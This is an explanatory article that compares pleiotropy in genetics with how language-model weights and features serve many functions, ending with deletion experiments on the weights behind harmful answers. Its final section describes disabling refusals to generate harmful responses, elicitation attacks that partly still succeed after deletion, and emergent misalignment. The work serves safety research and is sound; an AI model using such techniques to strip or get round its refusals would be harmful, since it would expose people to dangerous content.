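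Zhang objects that no experiment could refute universal pleiotropy, because its defenders can always attribute a missing effect to weak measurements. But *On the pleiotropic structure of the genotype-phenotype map* (2012) argues that findings of restricted pleiotropy depend heavily on statistical choices, such as how strong an effect must be to count.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that deleting any gene changes all 279 features of yeast cell shape, by amounts that follow a bell curve centered on zero with standard deviation σ. If experimenters can detect only changes larger than t, the average number of features they will count is

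279 × 2 × [1 − Φ(t/σ)]

where Φ(t/σ) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t/σ. Let t be 3, measured in units of the normal variation between cells. A gene with σ = 1 will then seem to affect less than one feature, a gene with σ = 1.3 about six, and a gene with σ = 3 about 89. Pleiotropy is universal in this example, yet the survey would report that most genes affect few traits and a few affect many. Real deletions in yeast do produce roughly bell-shaped effects, with a σ that varies from gene to gene. Zhang suggests that σ might be a better measure of pleiotropy than the count, because it should depend less on how sensitive the measurements are.

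The count also depends on how researchers divide up traits. A mutation that slows bone growth affects one trait if they measure height and dozens if they measure each bone. Percentages depend on which traits they measure, too. The typical region in the mouse skeleton survey affected six of 70 traits, or 8.6 percent. If the researchers had added 230 blood measurements that the region didn't influence, the figure would have dropped to 2 percent. Zhang notes that most surveys count every measured trait and leave out only those that correlate perfectly.

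The best evidence for modules comes from comparing real gene-trait networks with randomly shuffled ones. Researchers drew the yeast, worm and mouse results as networks in which a line joins each gene to each trait it affects. They shuffled the lines at random while keeping the number of lines for each gene and trait the same. The real networks were more modular than the shuffled ones by dozens of standard deviations. However, modules are not perfectly separate. *A Gene-Phenotype Network for the Laboratory Mouse* (Espinosa and Hancock, 2011) also found clear groups of genes, but some traits were spread diffusely across the network.

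Every gene may have some effect on every trait, with its large effects concentrated in a few related ones. The large effects matter most to someone planning to alter a gene. Highly pleiotropic genes are especially troublesome to alter because they also tend to affect each trait more strongly. If n is the number of traits a mutation affects and T is the total size of its effects, biologists describe the relationship as T = a × nᵇ. If b were 0.5, the typical effect on each trait would stay the same as n grows. The estimate for yeast cell shape is about 0.6, which implies that a mutation affecting ten times as many traits has about 26 percent more effect on each.

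### The omnigenic model

The number of variants that affect one trait is much larger than the number of traits that one gene affects. *An expanded view of complex traits* (Boyle, Li and Pritchard, 2017) analyzed the genetics of human height. An earlier study had found 697 regions with statistically significant effects, but together they explained only 16 percent of the variation in height. Boyle and colleagues estimated that more than 100,000 variants each have their own causal effect on height. The median variant in the genome was associated with a height difference of about 0.14 millimeters, a tenth of the median for the significant variants.

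They proposed the omnigenic model to explain such results. In this model, a modest number of core genes affect a trait directly, and the other genes active in the relevant cells, called peripheral genes, affect it by changing how the core genes behave. Cells regulate their genes through dense networks, in which any active gene is probably only a few steps from a core gene. Peripheral genes may outnumber core genes by 100 to 1 or more, so their small effects can add up to most of the total. At 100 to 1, if each core gene contributed 20 times as much variation as a peripheral gene, the peripheral genes would still account for five-sixths of it. *Trans Effects on Gene Expression Can Drive Omnigenic Inheritance* (Liu, Li and Pritchard, 2019) later gave the model a mathematical form that separates the direct contributions from the indirect ones.

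The model predicts what Boyle and colleagues call network pleiotropy. Two diseases that arise in the same type of cell will share many peripheral genes, even if they share no core gene and neither causes the other. Most of these shared effects should be weak. *HOPS* (2019) scored 767,057 variants for horizontal pleiotropy and found a similar pattern. There was much more pleiotropy than chance would produce, and most of the excess was in variants too weak to pass the usual significance test.

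The distinction between core and peripheral genes is less well established. Other geneticists replied that common diseases are more complicated than this distinction implies. Boyle and colleagues also suggest that the difference may be one of degree and that some diseases may have no core genes. *The interaction of biological network topology and mutation effects* (2026) adds that modules within the networks should confine many effects to particular pathways, so the model doesn't necessarily imply that every gene affects every trait.

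Even a list of the genes most strongly associated with a trait can be misleading about which genes matter most. *Specificity, length and luck drive gene rankings in association studies* (2025) examines burden tests, which compare people who carry a variant that disables a gene with people who don't. The expected strength of the result is proportional to γ² × p(1 − p), where γ² is the gene's importance for the trait and p is the frequency of disabling variants. Natural selection keeps these variants rare in genes that matter for many traits. When selection is strong, p(1 − p) is roughly proportional to L/Σγ², where L is the number of places where a disabling mutation could occur and Σγ² is the gene's importance summed over all traits that affect survival or reproduction. Substituting gives

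expected strength ∝ L × (γ² for this trait / Σγ² for all traits)

The ratio on the right measures how specific the gene is to the trait. For example, a gene with an importance of 4 for the trait and 40 in total has a ratio of 0.1, while a gene of the same length with an importance of 1 for the trait and 1.25 in total has a ratio of 0.8. The test would tend to rank the second gene higher, although the first is four times as important for the trait.

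### MAOA, the "warrior gene"

Few claims about genes and behavior have attracted more public attention than those about *MAOA*. The gene codes for monoamine oxidase A, an enzyme that breaks down serotonin, norepinephrine and dopamine, which carry signals between nerve cells.

The geneticist Han Brunner and colleagues connected the gene *MAOA* with aggression in *Abnormal Behavior Associated with a Point Mutation in the Structural Gene for Monoamine Oxidase A* (1993). They studied a large Dutch family in which several men had borderline intellectual disability and a history of behavior such as impulsive aggression, arson, attempted rape and exhibitionism. Five affected men had the same one-letter change in *MAOA*, which cut the protein short and left them without a working enzyme. The gene is on the X chromosome, so men have no second copy to make up for the loss.

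Experiments on mice supported a causal link. In 1995, Olivier Cases and colleagues described mice in which inserted DNA had disabled the gene. Adult males were unusually aggressive. The pups also trembled, were fearful and had trouble turning upright, and part of the cortex that processes touch had developed abnormally. Serotonin in the pups' brains was up to nine times the normal level. When the researchers gave the pups a drug that blocks serotonin production, their abnormal behavior disappeared, which suggests that the mutation caused this behavior vertically, through excess serotonin.

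Aggression was not the most consistent feature in people either. In 2016, Elizabeth Palmer and colleagues described two Australian families with damaging *MAOA* mutations. The affected men in one family were introverted and placid when doctors interviewed them, and relatives mentioned explosive outbursts only after the diagnosis. In the other family, one man had been explosively aggressive as a child and also had episodes of flushing, headaches and diarrhea. Brunner rejected the idea that *MAOA* is an "aggression gene" because he considered the relationship between an enzyme and a behavior too complicated.

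Newspaper reports of a "warrior gene" usually refer to a much more common variation in *MAOA*, the number of times a short sequence near the start of the gene repeats. In laboratory cells, some versions produce less of the enzyme. Avshalom Caspi and colleagues studied this variation in *Role of Genotype in the Cycle of Violence in Maltreated Children* (2002), using 442 men whom researchers in Dunedin, New Zealand, had followed since birth. About 37 percent had a low-activity version, which on its own made no significant difference to antisocial behavior. Among men maltreated as children, however, those with a low-activity version were more antisocial than the others. Maltreated men with a low-activity version made up 12 percent of the group and accounted for 44 percent of its violent convictions.

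Later results were mixed. Amy Byrd and Stephen Manuck combined 27 studies in 2014 and found a similar interaction in men, but not in women. That year, Brett Haberstick and colleagues found no such interaction among more than 4,000 American men. Brain scans have also raised doubts about the proposed mechanism. In 2007, Joanna Fowler and colleagues found that healthy men with the low-activity version did not have lower enzyme activity in their brains.

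The evidence that losing the enzyme completely can change behavior is strong, but that loss is very rare and changes much else as well. The common version, which about a third of men carry, has at most a modest effect that depends on childhood circumstances. A phrase like "the gene for aggression" makes it easy to mistakenly attribute the rare mutation's effects to these men.

### Do a gene's effects predict a drug's side effects?

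Doctors have prescribed drugs that block monoamine oxidase for depression since the 1950s. These drugs don't typically produce anything like the Dutch family's syndrome, perhaps because they act on a mature brain, whereas the men had lacked the enzyme since before birth. In the gut and liver, the enzyme also breaks down tyramine, a substance found in aged cheese, so patients who eat such cheese while taking some of these drugs can suffer a sudden and dangerous rise in blood pressure.

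Phuong Nguyen and colleagues tested whether genetics predicts side effects more generally, in *Phenotypes associated with genes encoding drug targets are predictive of clinical trial side effects* (2019). They sorted symptoms into 21 categories, mostly corresponding to organ systems. For each of 1,819 drugs, they checked whether variation in the gene for its target had a known effect in each category and whether patients had experienced side effects there. Side effects occurred in 30.0 percent of cases with such genetic evidence and 19.2 percent of cases without it, an odds ratio of 1.8. Genetic evidence therefore helps predict side effects, but most cases with it had no side effect, and many side effects occurred without it.

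Statins show why the prediction sometimes works. They lower cholesterol by blocking an enzyme that the gene *HMGCR* codes for, and they slightly increase the risk of diabetes. In 2015, Daniel Swerdlow and colleagues found that people born with cholesterol-lowering variants of *HMGCR* also had a slightly higher risk of diabetes. This suggests that at least part of this side effect comes from blocking the intended target, so a more precise statin would probably not eliminate it.

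The opposite happened with torcetrapib, a drug that blocks a protein called CETP. Pfizer abandoned it in 2006 after more patients died in the group taking it. The drug also raised blood pressure. Reecha Sofat and colleagues reported in 2010 that variants of the *CETP* gene changed people's blood fats much as the drug did but had no effect on their blood pressure. The drug therefore probably raised blood pressure by acting on something other than CETP. Making a drug more selective might remove a side effect of this kind, but it would not help with one caused by acting on the target itself.

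Some researchers hope that modular pleiotropy will lead to safer drugs. *Large-Scale Analyses of GWAS Identify Five Key Pleiotropic Genes* (2026) raises the possibility of targeting specific pathways with fewer unwanted effects. That would require target genes whose large effects are confined to one module, and the only way to identify them is to survey many traits.

### What carries over to language models

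Biologists have sometimes used artificial neural networks to study pleiotropy. *The emergence of complexity and restricted pleiotropy in adapting networks* (Le Nagard, Chao and Tenaillon, 2011) describes simulated evolution of such networks. Networks suit this work because an experimenter can control them completely. *From genotypes to organisms* (Manrubia, Cuesta and colleagues, 2020) notes that exhaustive studies of how genes produce traits have mostly been possible only where a computer can work out the trait from the genes. A language model meets that condition. Researchers can change one weight by an exact amount, rerun the model on the same prompt and then restore the old value. The other weights stay the same throughout, whereas a gene can be inherited along with linked stretches of DNA.

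Researchers studying language models can also detect far smaller effects than biologists can. If they compare the probabilities the model assigns to each token, rather than the text it writes, even a tiny change will usually show up. By this measure, almost any weight in use affects almost every output slightly, so something close to universal pleiotropy is true of language models. Counting the behaviors a weight affects is therefore of little use without a threshold for effect size. As in the yeast calculation, reporting the sizes of the effects is more informative.

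The main obstacle is the number of weights. A model with 8 billion weights has about 32 billion billion pairs of them, and many behaviors depend on much larger combinations. Gradients, the rates of change that training algorithms calculate, estimate the effect of a small change to every weight at once. Geneticists have nothing comparable for genes. But these estimates can be wrong for large changes, such as setting thousands of weights to zero together.

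A model's weights also have no natural units comparable to genes. A gene's boundaries can be disputed, but cells do copy particular stretches of DNA and use them to make particular products. Researchers studying a model can choose single weights, neurons, directions or whole layers, and the amount of pleiotropy they find may depend on that choice. Behaviors are as hard to divide as traits. "Harmful answers" could be one behavior or hundreds, depending on whether a test counts topics such as poisons and fraud separately.

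Timing also matters, because a mutation like the one in the Dutch family is present throughout development, while a drug acts on a body that has already formed. Deleting weights from a trained model is more like giving a drug, because the rest of the network developed with those weights in place. Training a new model without certain examples is closer to a mutation. Deleting weights and leaving out examples could therefore have different side effects, even if both reduced the same behavior. The differences between the two yeast strains are another reason to measure side effects separately in each model.

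## Mathematical arguments: why one component serves many functions

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it responds to several unrelated things. One such neuron is active on images of both cats and cars. The definition in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also requires that changing the neuron's activity affect the model's behavior related to each of those things. A neuron that meets this definition is pleiotropic, because it affects more than one behavior.

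Sometimes one component serves many functions only because of the choice of coordinates. A "feature" is a property that a network represents, such as "plural" or "toxic", and researchers usually assume that each feature has its own direction. Suppose that a layer has two neurons and represents two features. If feature A has the direction (1, 0) and feature B has (0, 1), each neuron responds to one feature. If we rotate both directions by 45 degrees, they become (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), and each neuron responds to both features. Deleting either neuron now damages both features. But the two directions are still at right angles, so removing a direction instead of a neuron can delete one feature and leave the other intact.

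Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) point out in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* that a change of coordinates like this need not alter what the network does, as long as no nonlinear function intervenes. This holds for the running vector that passes between layers, so its individual entries have no special meaning. But the function g acts on each neuron separately, which gives training some reason to align features with neurons.

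Rotation can't remove the overlap between features in superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. In two dimensions, at most two directions can be at right angles to each other, so a third feature must overlap with at least one of the others.

### How features come to overlap

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced superposition in networks simple enough to analyze mathematically. Each network received a list of numbers x, one for the strength of each feature. It compressed the list into a shorter vector h and then computed a reconstruction x′:

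h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction of feature i, b is a list of constants that training also sets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training reduced the sum of Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² over all features, where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

With five features and two dimensions, the result depended on how often the features were present. When they were always present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and left out the other three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, the network stored the four most important ones as two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

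An example with two features shows why rarity matters. Suppose feature A has the direction +1 on a line and feature B has the direction −1. If only A is present, at full strength, h is 1. The reading for A is ReLU(1) = 1 and the reading for B is ReLU(−1) = 0, so both are correct. If both features are present at full strength, they cancel out and both readings are wrongly 0. But if each feature appears independently a tenth of the time, they appear together only a hundredth of the time, so sharing the line causes little error on average.

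Elhage and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between the benefit of representing a feature and the interference it causes. Without ReLU, the loss is roughly

Σ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σ Iⱼ(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where the second sum covers all pairs of different features. The first term shrinks as the network represents more features at full length. The second grows as they overlap, and in a network without ReLU it always grows enough to make extra features not worth storing. With ReLU, when one feature is present at full strength, the interference becomes Σ Iⱼ ReLU(Wᵢ · Wⱼ + bⱼ)². Opposed directions then cost nothing, and a negative bⱼ can filter out a small positive overlap.

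Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear how far these results apply to real networks. Four years later, Barez and colleagues still describe superposition in language models as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons also do not prove that a network has too few neurons for its features. Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Lecomte and colleagues in which such neurons formed even though there were enough neurons for every feature.

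### Which features get their own dimension

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, measure how much room each feature gets. They define a feature's capacity as the fraction of a dimension that the network devotes to it:

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ · Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

The sum includes feature i itself, so a feature that overlaps with nothing has a capacity of 1. In an opposed pair, each feature has a capacity of 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. In a regular pentagon, each has 0.4. The features' total capacity can't exceed the number of dimensions. Both arrangements reach that limit, since the pair totals 1 in one dimension and the pentagon totals 2 in two dimensions.

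Training should put capacity where it reduces the loss most. Scherlis and colleagues calculated the best allocation exactly for a simple network in which feature i has importance vᵢ. The allocation depends on a threshold λ, set by the total capacity available, and on the kurtosis k, which is high when features are usually absent but occasionally strong. A feature gets a whole dimension if vᵢ is above λ, nothing if vᵢ is below 2λ/(k − 1), and a share of a dimension if vᵢ is between the two. If k is 21, for example, features with an importance between λ/10 and λ share dimensions. At k = 3, the value for a bell curve, that range disappears and no features share.

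In a language model, the importance of toxicity would be how much representing it improves next-token prediction across the training text. So two models of the same size could use different amounts of their capacity to represent toxicity if their training data differed.

### How much overlap is unavoidable

Overlap matters to engineers because it spreads the effects of an edit. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, who were studying how the amount of toxic training data affects overlap, define the entanglement of a feature as its largest absolute cosine similarity with any other feature:

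Eᵢ = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

From here on, vᵢ is the direction of feature i, scaled to length one. The dot product vᵢ · vⱼ is the cosine of the angle between two directions. It is 0 when they are perpendicular, 1 when they are identical, and −1 when they are opposite. Li and colleagues use the absolute value because opposite directions are just as entangled as identical ones.

Suppose that an engineer steers a model away from toxicity by subtracting the toxicity direction vₜ with strength a. The activity changes from h to h − avₜ, and the reading for another feature j becomes

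vⱼ · (h − avₜ) = vⱼ · h − a(vⱼ · vₜ)

The reading for feature j shifts by a times the cosine similarity. If a is 5, the reading falls by 1 when the similarity is 0.2 and rises by 1 when it is −0.2. The shift is the same whether or not the text is toxic. Removing the direction altogether instead shifts the reading by (h · vₜ)(vⱼ · vₜ), which is small when the text produces little activity along the toxicity direction. For the same overlap, removal should therefore disturb harmless text less than a strong subtraction does.

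A result called the Welch bound gives the least overlap that a crowded layer can have. With N features in M dimensions, where N is larger than M,

largest overlap ≥ √[(N − M) / ((N − 1)M)]

The proof starts from the fact that the squared cosine similarities of N directions, including each direction's similarity with itself, add up to at least N²/M. Subtracting the N self-similarities and dividing by the N(N − 1) remaining pairs gives the smallest possible average, which is the expression under the root. The largest squared similarity between two different directions can't be smaller than that average.

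Li and colleagues trained a tiny language model with 12 features and 4 dimensions, for which the bound is about 0.43. For 100,000 features in 4,096 dimensions, the width of the smaller Llama 3 model, it is about 0.015. If every overlap were that small, subtracting toxicity with a strength of 5 would shift each of the other readings by less than 0.08. Nobody knows how many features a real model represents, partly because researchers don't agree on what counts as a feature. But however many there are, the bound can't exceed 1/√M, which is about 0.016 for this model. Elhage and colleagues also note that the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Having more features than dimensions therefore forces only slight overlap in a large model.

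The bound applies to the largest overlap among all pairs, so an individual feature can overlap less with the others. Toxicity could in principle have a dimension to itself, at right angles to every other feature, while the other features shared the remaining dimensions. In the 4-dimensional model, this would raise the bound for the other 11 features from 0.43 to 0.52. With 4,096 dimensions, it would raise the bound for the other 99,999 features by about 0.01 percent.

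A clean toxicity direction is mathematically possible, but training may not produce one. In Li and colleagues' tiny model, the average entanglement was around 0.8, nearly twice the minimum. Sharkey and colleagues note that the arrangement of features seems to reflect their meaning and function. The direction for toxicity may therefore lie close to those for anger or profanity, which often occur in the same text. If these directions overlap because the features are related, rather than because the model lacks room, a wider model would not necessarily separate them.

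Even a direction with no overlap can serve several functions. Later layers might use the same toxicity reading both to continue an insult and to recognize one, much as yeast cells make two products with a single reaction of the *HIS7* enzyme. Removing the direction would then affect both behaviors, even though its entanglement is zero.

### Sparse autoencoders

One reply to these arguments is that pleiotropy appears only because we chose the wrong parts. A chromosome affects far more traits than a gene does because it contains many genes, and a neuron may be a similarly poor unit. But the other obvious units are no better. Sharkey and colleagues report that attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, are also polysemantic, and that some representations may span several layers.

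A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that describes a layer's activity in different units. It approximates the activity vector h as

h ≈ Dz

Each column of D is a direction, and z lists how active each direction is. There are many more directions than dimensions (32 times as many in Solinsky and Pakhomov's autoencoders), but only a few are active on any token. The standard training method minimizes |h − Dz|² + λΣ|zᵢ|. The first term penalizes inaccuracy, the second penalizes activity, and λ now sets the balance between them. Researchers then label each direction by reading the passages on which it is active. Anthropic trained an autoencoder with 34 million directions on its model Claude 3 Sonnet, and one of them was often active in passages about the Golden Gate Bridge.

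These units are often more specific than neurons, and some of them control what their labels suggest. Solinsky and Pakhomov studied how Pythia-70m, a small language model, chooses between verbs such as "is" and "are". After phrases like "the men in the park", removing the features for plural nouns and plural verbs made the model produce singular verbs. Features for the singular had less effect, which suggests that the model marks the plural and uses the singular by default. Two larger models gave similar results. However, some features that were active on plural nouns had no effect on the verb, so a label alone did not show what a feature did.

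Other results cast doubt on whether autoencoders find single-function units. Barez and colleagues describe a problem called absorption. A feature for words that start with S may stay inactive on "short" because a separate feature for that word is active instead. If this happened to a toxicity feature, removing it would miss any kinds of toxic text that narrower features had absorbed. Features can also split. A small autoencoder may have a single feature that is active on "bank", while a larger autoencoder has separate features for investment banks and river banks. The number of functions a feature seems to have therefore depends partly on the size of the autoencoder.

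The features an autoencoder finds also depend on its training data. Sharkey and colleagues cite a finding that autoencoders trained on pretraining text generally lacked good features for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chats had them. Autoencoders also miss some of the model's activity. When OpenAI researchers replaced part of GPT-4's activity with the output of an autoencoder with 16 million directions, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computation. The functions of the missed activity remain unknown.

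### Parameter decomposition

Autoencoders divide up a model's activity, whereas many claims about harmful behavior concern its weights. According to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), if training writes mechanisms into the weights, it is natural to look for them there. Parameter decomposition does this by expressing each matrix of weights as a sum of simple pieces called subcomponents:

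W = Σ U_c V_cᵀ

Subcomponent c responds to the pattern V_c in the input vector and adds the pattern U_c to the output. Each weight is an entry of W and equals the sum of one number from every subcomponent. This is the most direct mathematical reason why single weights serve many functions. Deleting a weight alters every subcomponent that has a nonzero number in that position.

A matrix can be split into such pieces in infinitely many ways, so the method needs further requirements. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) looked for pieces that add up to the original weights, where the network needs only a few of them for any one input. Their method recovered known mechanisms in toy models.

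Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a stricter version to a complete language model with 67 million weights. For each input, they wanted to be able to delete any combination of unneeded subcomponents, wholly or partly, without changing the output. During training, an algorithm searched for the deletions that changed the output most.

The resulting decomposition had 9,972 subcomponents in use, or more than 400 per matrix on average, and the model needed about 205 of them at each token. Many had recognizable roles, such as responding to "and", "or" and "but". They also didn't split as autoencoder features do, since the number in use stayed roughly the same when the researchers varied the number available eightfold. But the supposedly unneeded subcomponents still had some effect on the output. Deletions chosen by a short search changed it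 moderately, and deletions chosen by a longer search destroyed it.

The researchers saw signs that some subcomponents had two unrelated roles, one when the arriving vector strongly matched V_c and the other when it strongly matched the opposite pattern. This resembles the opposed pairs in the toy model. Deleting such a subcomponent would remove both roles. Polygenicity also persisted. After the text "< u", the model gave a closing bracket a probability of about 12 percent, and it took 162 subcomponents to explain that one prediction in a way that could withstand damaging deletions.

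Bushnaq and colleagues then tested whether a subcomponent with an apparently single function makes a good target for editing. They chose one that was active on the first character of emoticons such as ":)" and changed its output pattern so that the model would predict ":o" instead. For comparison, they used LoRA to train the same layer to make this change while leaving other predictions alone. With 947 training examples, LoRA had fewer side effects than the manual edit, near the emoticons and in other text. With only 10 examples, LoRA had fewer side effects near the emoticons but more in other text.

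The researchers deliberately chose emoticons as a favorable case, because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted exclusively to them. Even so, retraining with a penalty on side effects gave a cleaner result once it had enough examples. Finding a specific unit was useful mainly when examples were scarce. An informal case study on LessWrong, *exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, was more encouraging. It used the same decomposition and got better results after restricting fine-tuning to the one subcomponent whose label mentioned only German.

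### Is there one right set of units?

Better units would settle how pleiotropic a network is only if there were a single correct set of them, and different sets may fit equally well. The pentagon in the toy model is an example. If its directions are numbered 1 to 5 around the circle, features 1 and 3 at full strength add up to a vector along direction 2 with a length of about 0.62. Feature 2 alone, at a strength of 0.62, would produce the same activity, so a method that prefers fewer active features will report feature 2.

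Repeated runs suggest that the ambiguity is common in practice. According to Barez and colleagues, often fewer than half of an autoencoder's features stay the same when researchers retrain it from a different random start, although frequent features with clear meanings tend to be more stable. Bushnaq and colleagues compared separate runs of their method by matching each subcomponent with its closest counterpart. The average cosine similarity was about 0.5 for both the input and the output patterns, compared with 0.13 before training. They suggest there may be "an entire space" of equally good sets of mechanisms rather than a single correct one.

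If so, the number of functions a component has depends partly on how we describe the model, just as the number of traits a gene affects depends on whether researchers count height or individual bones. But the description does not change the effects of an edit. Once an engineer sets certain weights to zero, the model gives the same answers whether we describe the change as removing one feature or damaging 300 subcomponents.

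## Deletion experiments: removing the weights that support harmful answers

Researchers can run a deletion experiment without agreeing on how to divide a model into units. Orgad and colleagues used one to look for the weights behind harmful answers, mainly in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Instruct models, with 14 and 32 billion weights. Deleting about 0.0005 to 0.001 percent of the weights sharply reduced harmful answers. In a model with 8 billion weights, that is about 40,000 to 80,000 weights, fewer than the total in ten neurons.

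### How the researchers chose the weights

They started with 412 requests from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, and paired each one with a harmful response. The model under study wrote these responses itself, with its refusals disabled. The loss for each pair is

L = −log p(response | request)

which is low when the model gives the response a high probability. Each weight w then gets a score:

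I(w) = average of (w × ∂L/∂w)

A weight's score is w × ∂L/∂w, averaged over all the pairs. Setting w to zero changes it by −w, so the loss should change by about −w × ∂L/∂w. For example, if w is 0.5 and ∂L/∂w is −0.02, the score is −0.01, and deleting the weight should raise the loss by about 0.01. Weights with strongly negative scores therefore support harmful responses. Weights with positive scores make such responses less likely, so the researchers left them in place. The pruning method they adapted uses the absolute value of the score, which would have mixed the two groups.

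A second score identifies weights that matter for harmless tasks. The researchers repeated the calculation on 412 ordinary instructions and answers, from a dataset without safety-related examples. This time they did use the absolute value, so a weight scored high if harmless answers were sensitive to it in either direction. They then deleted the weights that were on the first list but not on the second:

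deleted set = (top weights for harmful responses) − (top weights for harmless tasks)

For Llama, the first list held the top 0.004 percent of weights (about 320,000), and the second held the top 0.07 percent (about 5.6 million). The researchers tried many combinations of list lengths for each model. They chose the one that preserved the most accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, while keeping the StrongREJECT score for harmful answers below 0.1 on 100 other AdvBench requests.

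### Effects on harmful answers

On AdvBench requests, the deletion lowered Llama's average StrongREJECT score from 0.55 to 0.04 and the smaller Qwen model's from 0.17 to zero. The researchers had to elicit answers to these requests because the unedited models would usually have refused. Each model lost four percentage points of accuracy on TriviaQA and four or five points on a group of standard language tests.

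The deletion was less effective on unfamiliar requests when the model could not refuse. On 150 requests from HEx-PHI, a separate collection, it lowered Llama's score from 0.67 to 0.35. The smaller Qwen model ended at 0.13 and the larger one at 0.46. Another kind of attempt to elicit harmful answers also still partly worked on Llama. At full strength, it produced a score of 0.43 before the deletion and 0.24 after. At one weaker setting, the edited model scored slightly higher than the original. The same attempts got almost nothing harmful from the edited Qwen models.

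To find out whether different harms depend on the same weights, Orgad and colleagues deleted weights chosen using one category of requests and tested the model on another. They first removed requests that belonged to both categories, such as a request for malware that steals personal data, which is also a privacy violation. Weights chosen using malware requests also mattered for hate speech, physical harm and adult content, and every other category they used gave a similar result. The weights chosen for different harms also overlapped more with each other than with those chosen for answering trivia questions. These weights are therefore pleiotropic across types of harm. The team also used deletion to reduce emergent misalignment, the broad misbehavior that can follow training on narrow harmful examples.

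### Would deleting other weights have done the same?

Deleting tens of thousands of weights might weaken any demanding behavior, whichever weights they are. To check, the researchers deleted random sets that matched the chosen ones in the number of weights from each matrix and in the sizes of those weights. They repeated this three times. Neither harmful answers nor general abilities changed noticeably, so the effect depends on which weights are deleted.

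In a stricter comparison, they protected the top-ranked weights and deleted a similar number from the next ranks. This also reduced harmful answers, but by less than deleting the top-ranked weights did, and the difference was largest in the Qwen models and in the hardest tests. In Llama, deleting the lower-ranked weights did more damage to the model's ability to follow instructions. The ranking is therefore informative, but there is no sharp boundary below which weights stop supporting harmful answers. The genetics of height is similar, with many small contributions beyond the few that stand out.

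Random deletion still can't show that the chosen location is the only one that would work. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) describes a tougher test, on edits meant to make a model more truthful. The researchers searched for the best possible edit to each of 24 randomly chosen attention heads. For five of the heads, that edit worked as well as the best edits elsewhere, although probes had found little information about truth in those five. This agrees with what Hase and colleagues found for edits to facts. A comparable test for harmful answers would exclude the chosen weights, search a randomly chosen part of the network for the best set to delete, and measure how well deleting that set works. The experiment with next-ranked weights comes closest, and its partial success suggests that the chosen set has weaker alternatives.

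Orgad and colleagues also tested whether their method would separate any ability it was applied to from the rest. They applied it to factual recall, using 1,000 TriviaQA questions to choose which weights to remove. In all three models, the ability to write harmful answers fell roughly in proportion to factual accuracy, so the method doesn't automatically produce a clean separation.

Factual recall is a hard case, though, because many other abilities depend on it. A model that has lost facts gives less specific answers, so its StrongREJECT score was likely to fall even if factual recall and harmful answers rely on different weights. Narrower abilities, such as writing recipes or giving legal advice, would make a fairer comparison. If the method could remove those with as little effect on other abilities, harmful answers would be just one of many separable behaviors.

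### Safety training and model size

The researchers suspected that safety training creates the separation. They deleted increasing numbers of weights from base models and their chat versions, and recorded the largest reduction in harmful answers they achieved while lowering TriviaQA accuracy by no more than five percentage points. The models could still refuse in the first test but not in the second, which the researchers ran only on chat models.

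| Model | Reduction when the model could refuse | Reduction with refusal unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 47.5% | not tested |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 92.2% | 82.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, base | 93.5% | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 96.3% | 95.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, base | 93.4% | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 94.0% | 90.8% |
| Mistral-7B, base | 18.3% | not tested |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 65.5% | 12.2% |
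| OLMo-3-7B, base | 37.1% | not tested |
| OLMo-3-7B after supervised fine-tuning | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| OLMo-3-7B after DPO | 98.0% | 83.1% |
| OLMo-3-7B after reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 72.8% |

These are the best results from many trials on AdvBench requests, so the differences between models are more reliable than the absolute figures. Percentages can also make a small drop look large. The smaller Qwen chat model started at only 0.17 in the first test, so its 96.3 percent reduction is a drop of 0.16 points, compared with 0.53 points for Llama's 92.2 percent reduction.

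Mistral-7B-Instruct was trained to follow instructions but had no explicit safety training. Deletion made it refuse far more often, which accounts for much of its improvement in the first test. When it could not refuse, most of that improvement disappeared. The OLMo model showed similar results after supervised fine-tuning. The researchers could remove most of its harmful answers without relying on refusal only after DPO.

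Orgad and colleagues infer that the separation develops in two stages. Training first adds refusal, which blocks harmful answers without removing the ability to write them. Further training then concentrates that ability in fewer weights. They caution that only a controlled experiment could show whether DPO itself is responsible, because each OLMo stage also changed many other things. Kaustubh Ponkshe and colleagues, by contrast, found no distinct subspace for safety when they studied how fine-tuning changes models.

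The base Qwen models don't fit this account, because they were almost as separable as the chat versions. Orgad and colleagues suggest that Qwen's pretraining data already contained examples of safe behavior. They point out that even before any deletion, the smaller base model refused or added warnings in 48 percent of its responses, and the larger one in 40 percent. After deletion, these figures rose to 79 and 96 percent.

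The initial rates are weak evidence, however. At one stage of its pretraining, OLMo refused or gave warnings in 45 percent of responses, yet deletion reduced its harmful answers by only 46.4 percent at best and made its refusals rarer. The increase in Qwen's refusals after deletion supports the explanation better. Across all the models, larger reductions in harmful answers tended to go with larger increases in refusal (correlation 0.66). But size could also be a factor, because the two Qwen models were larger than the other base models, which had only 7 or 8 billion weights.

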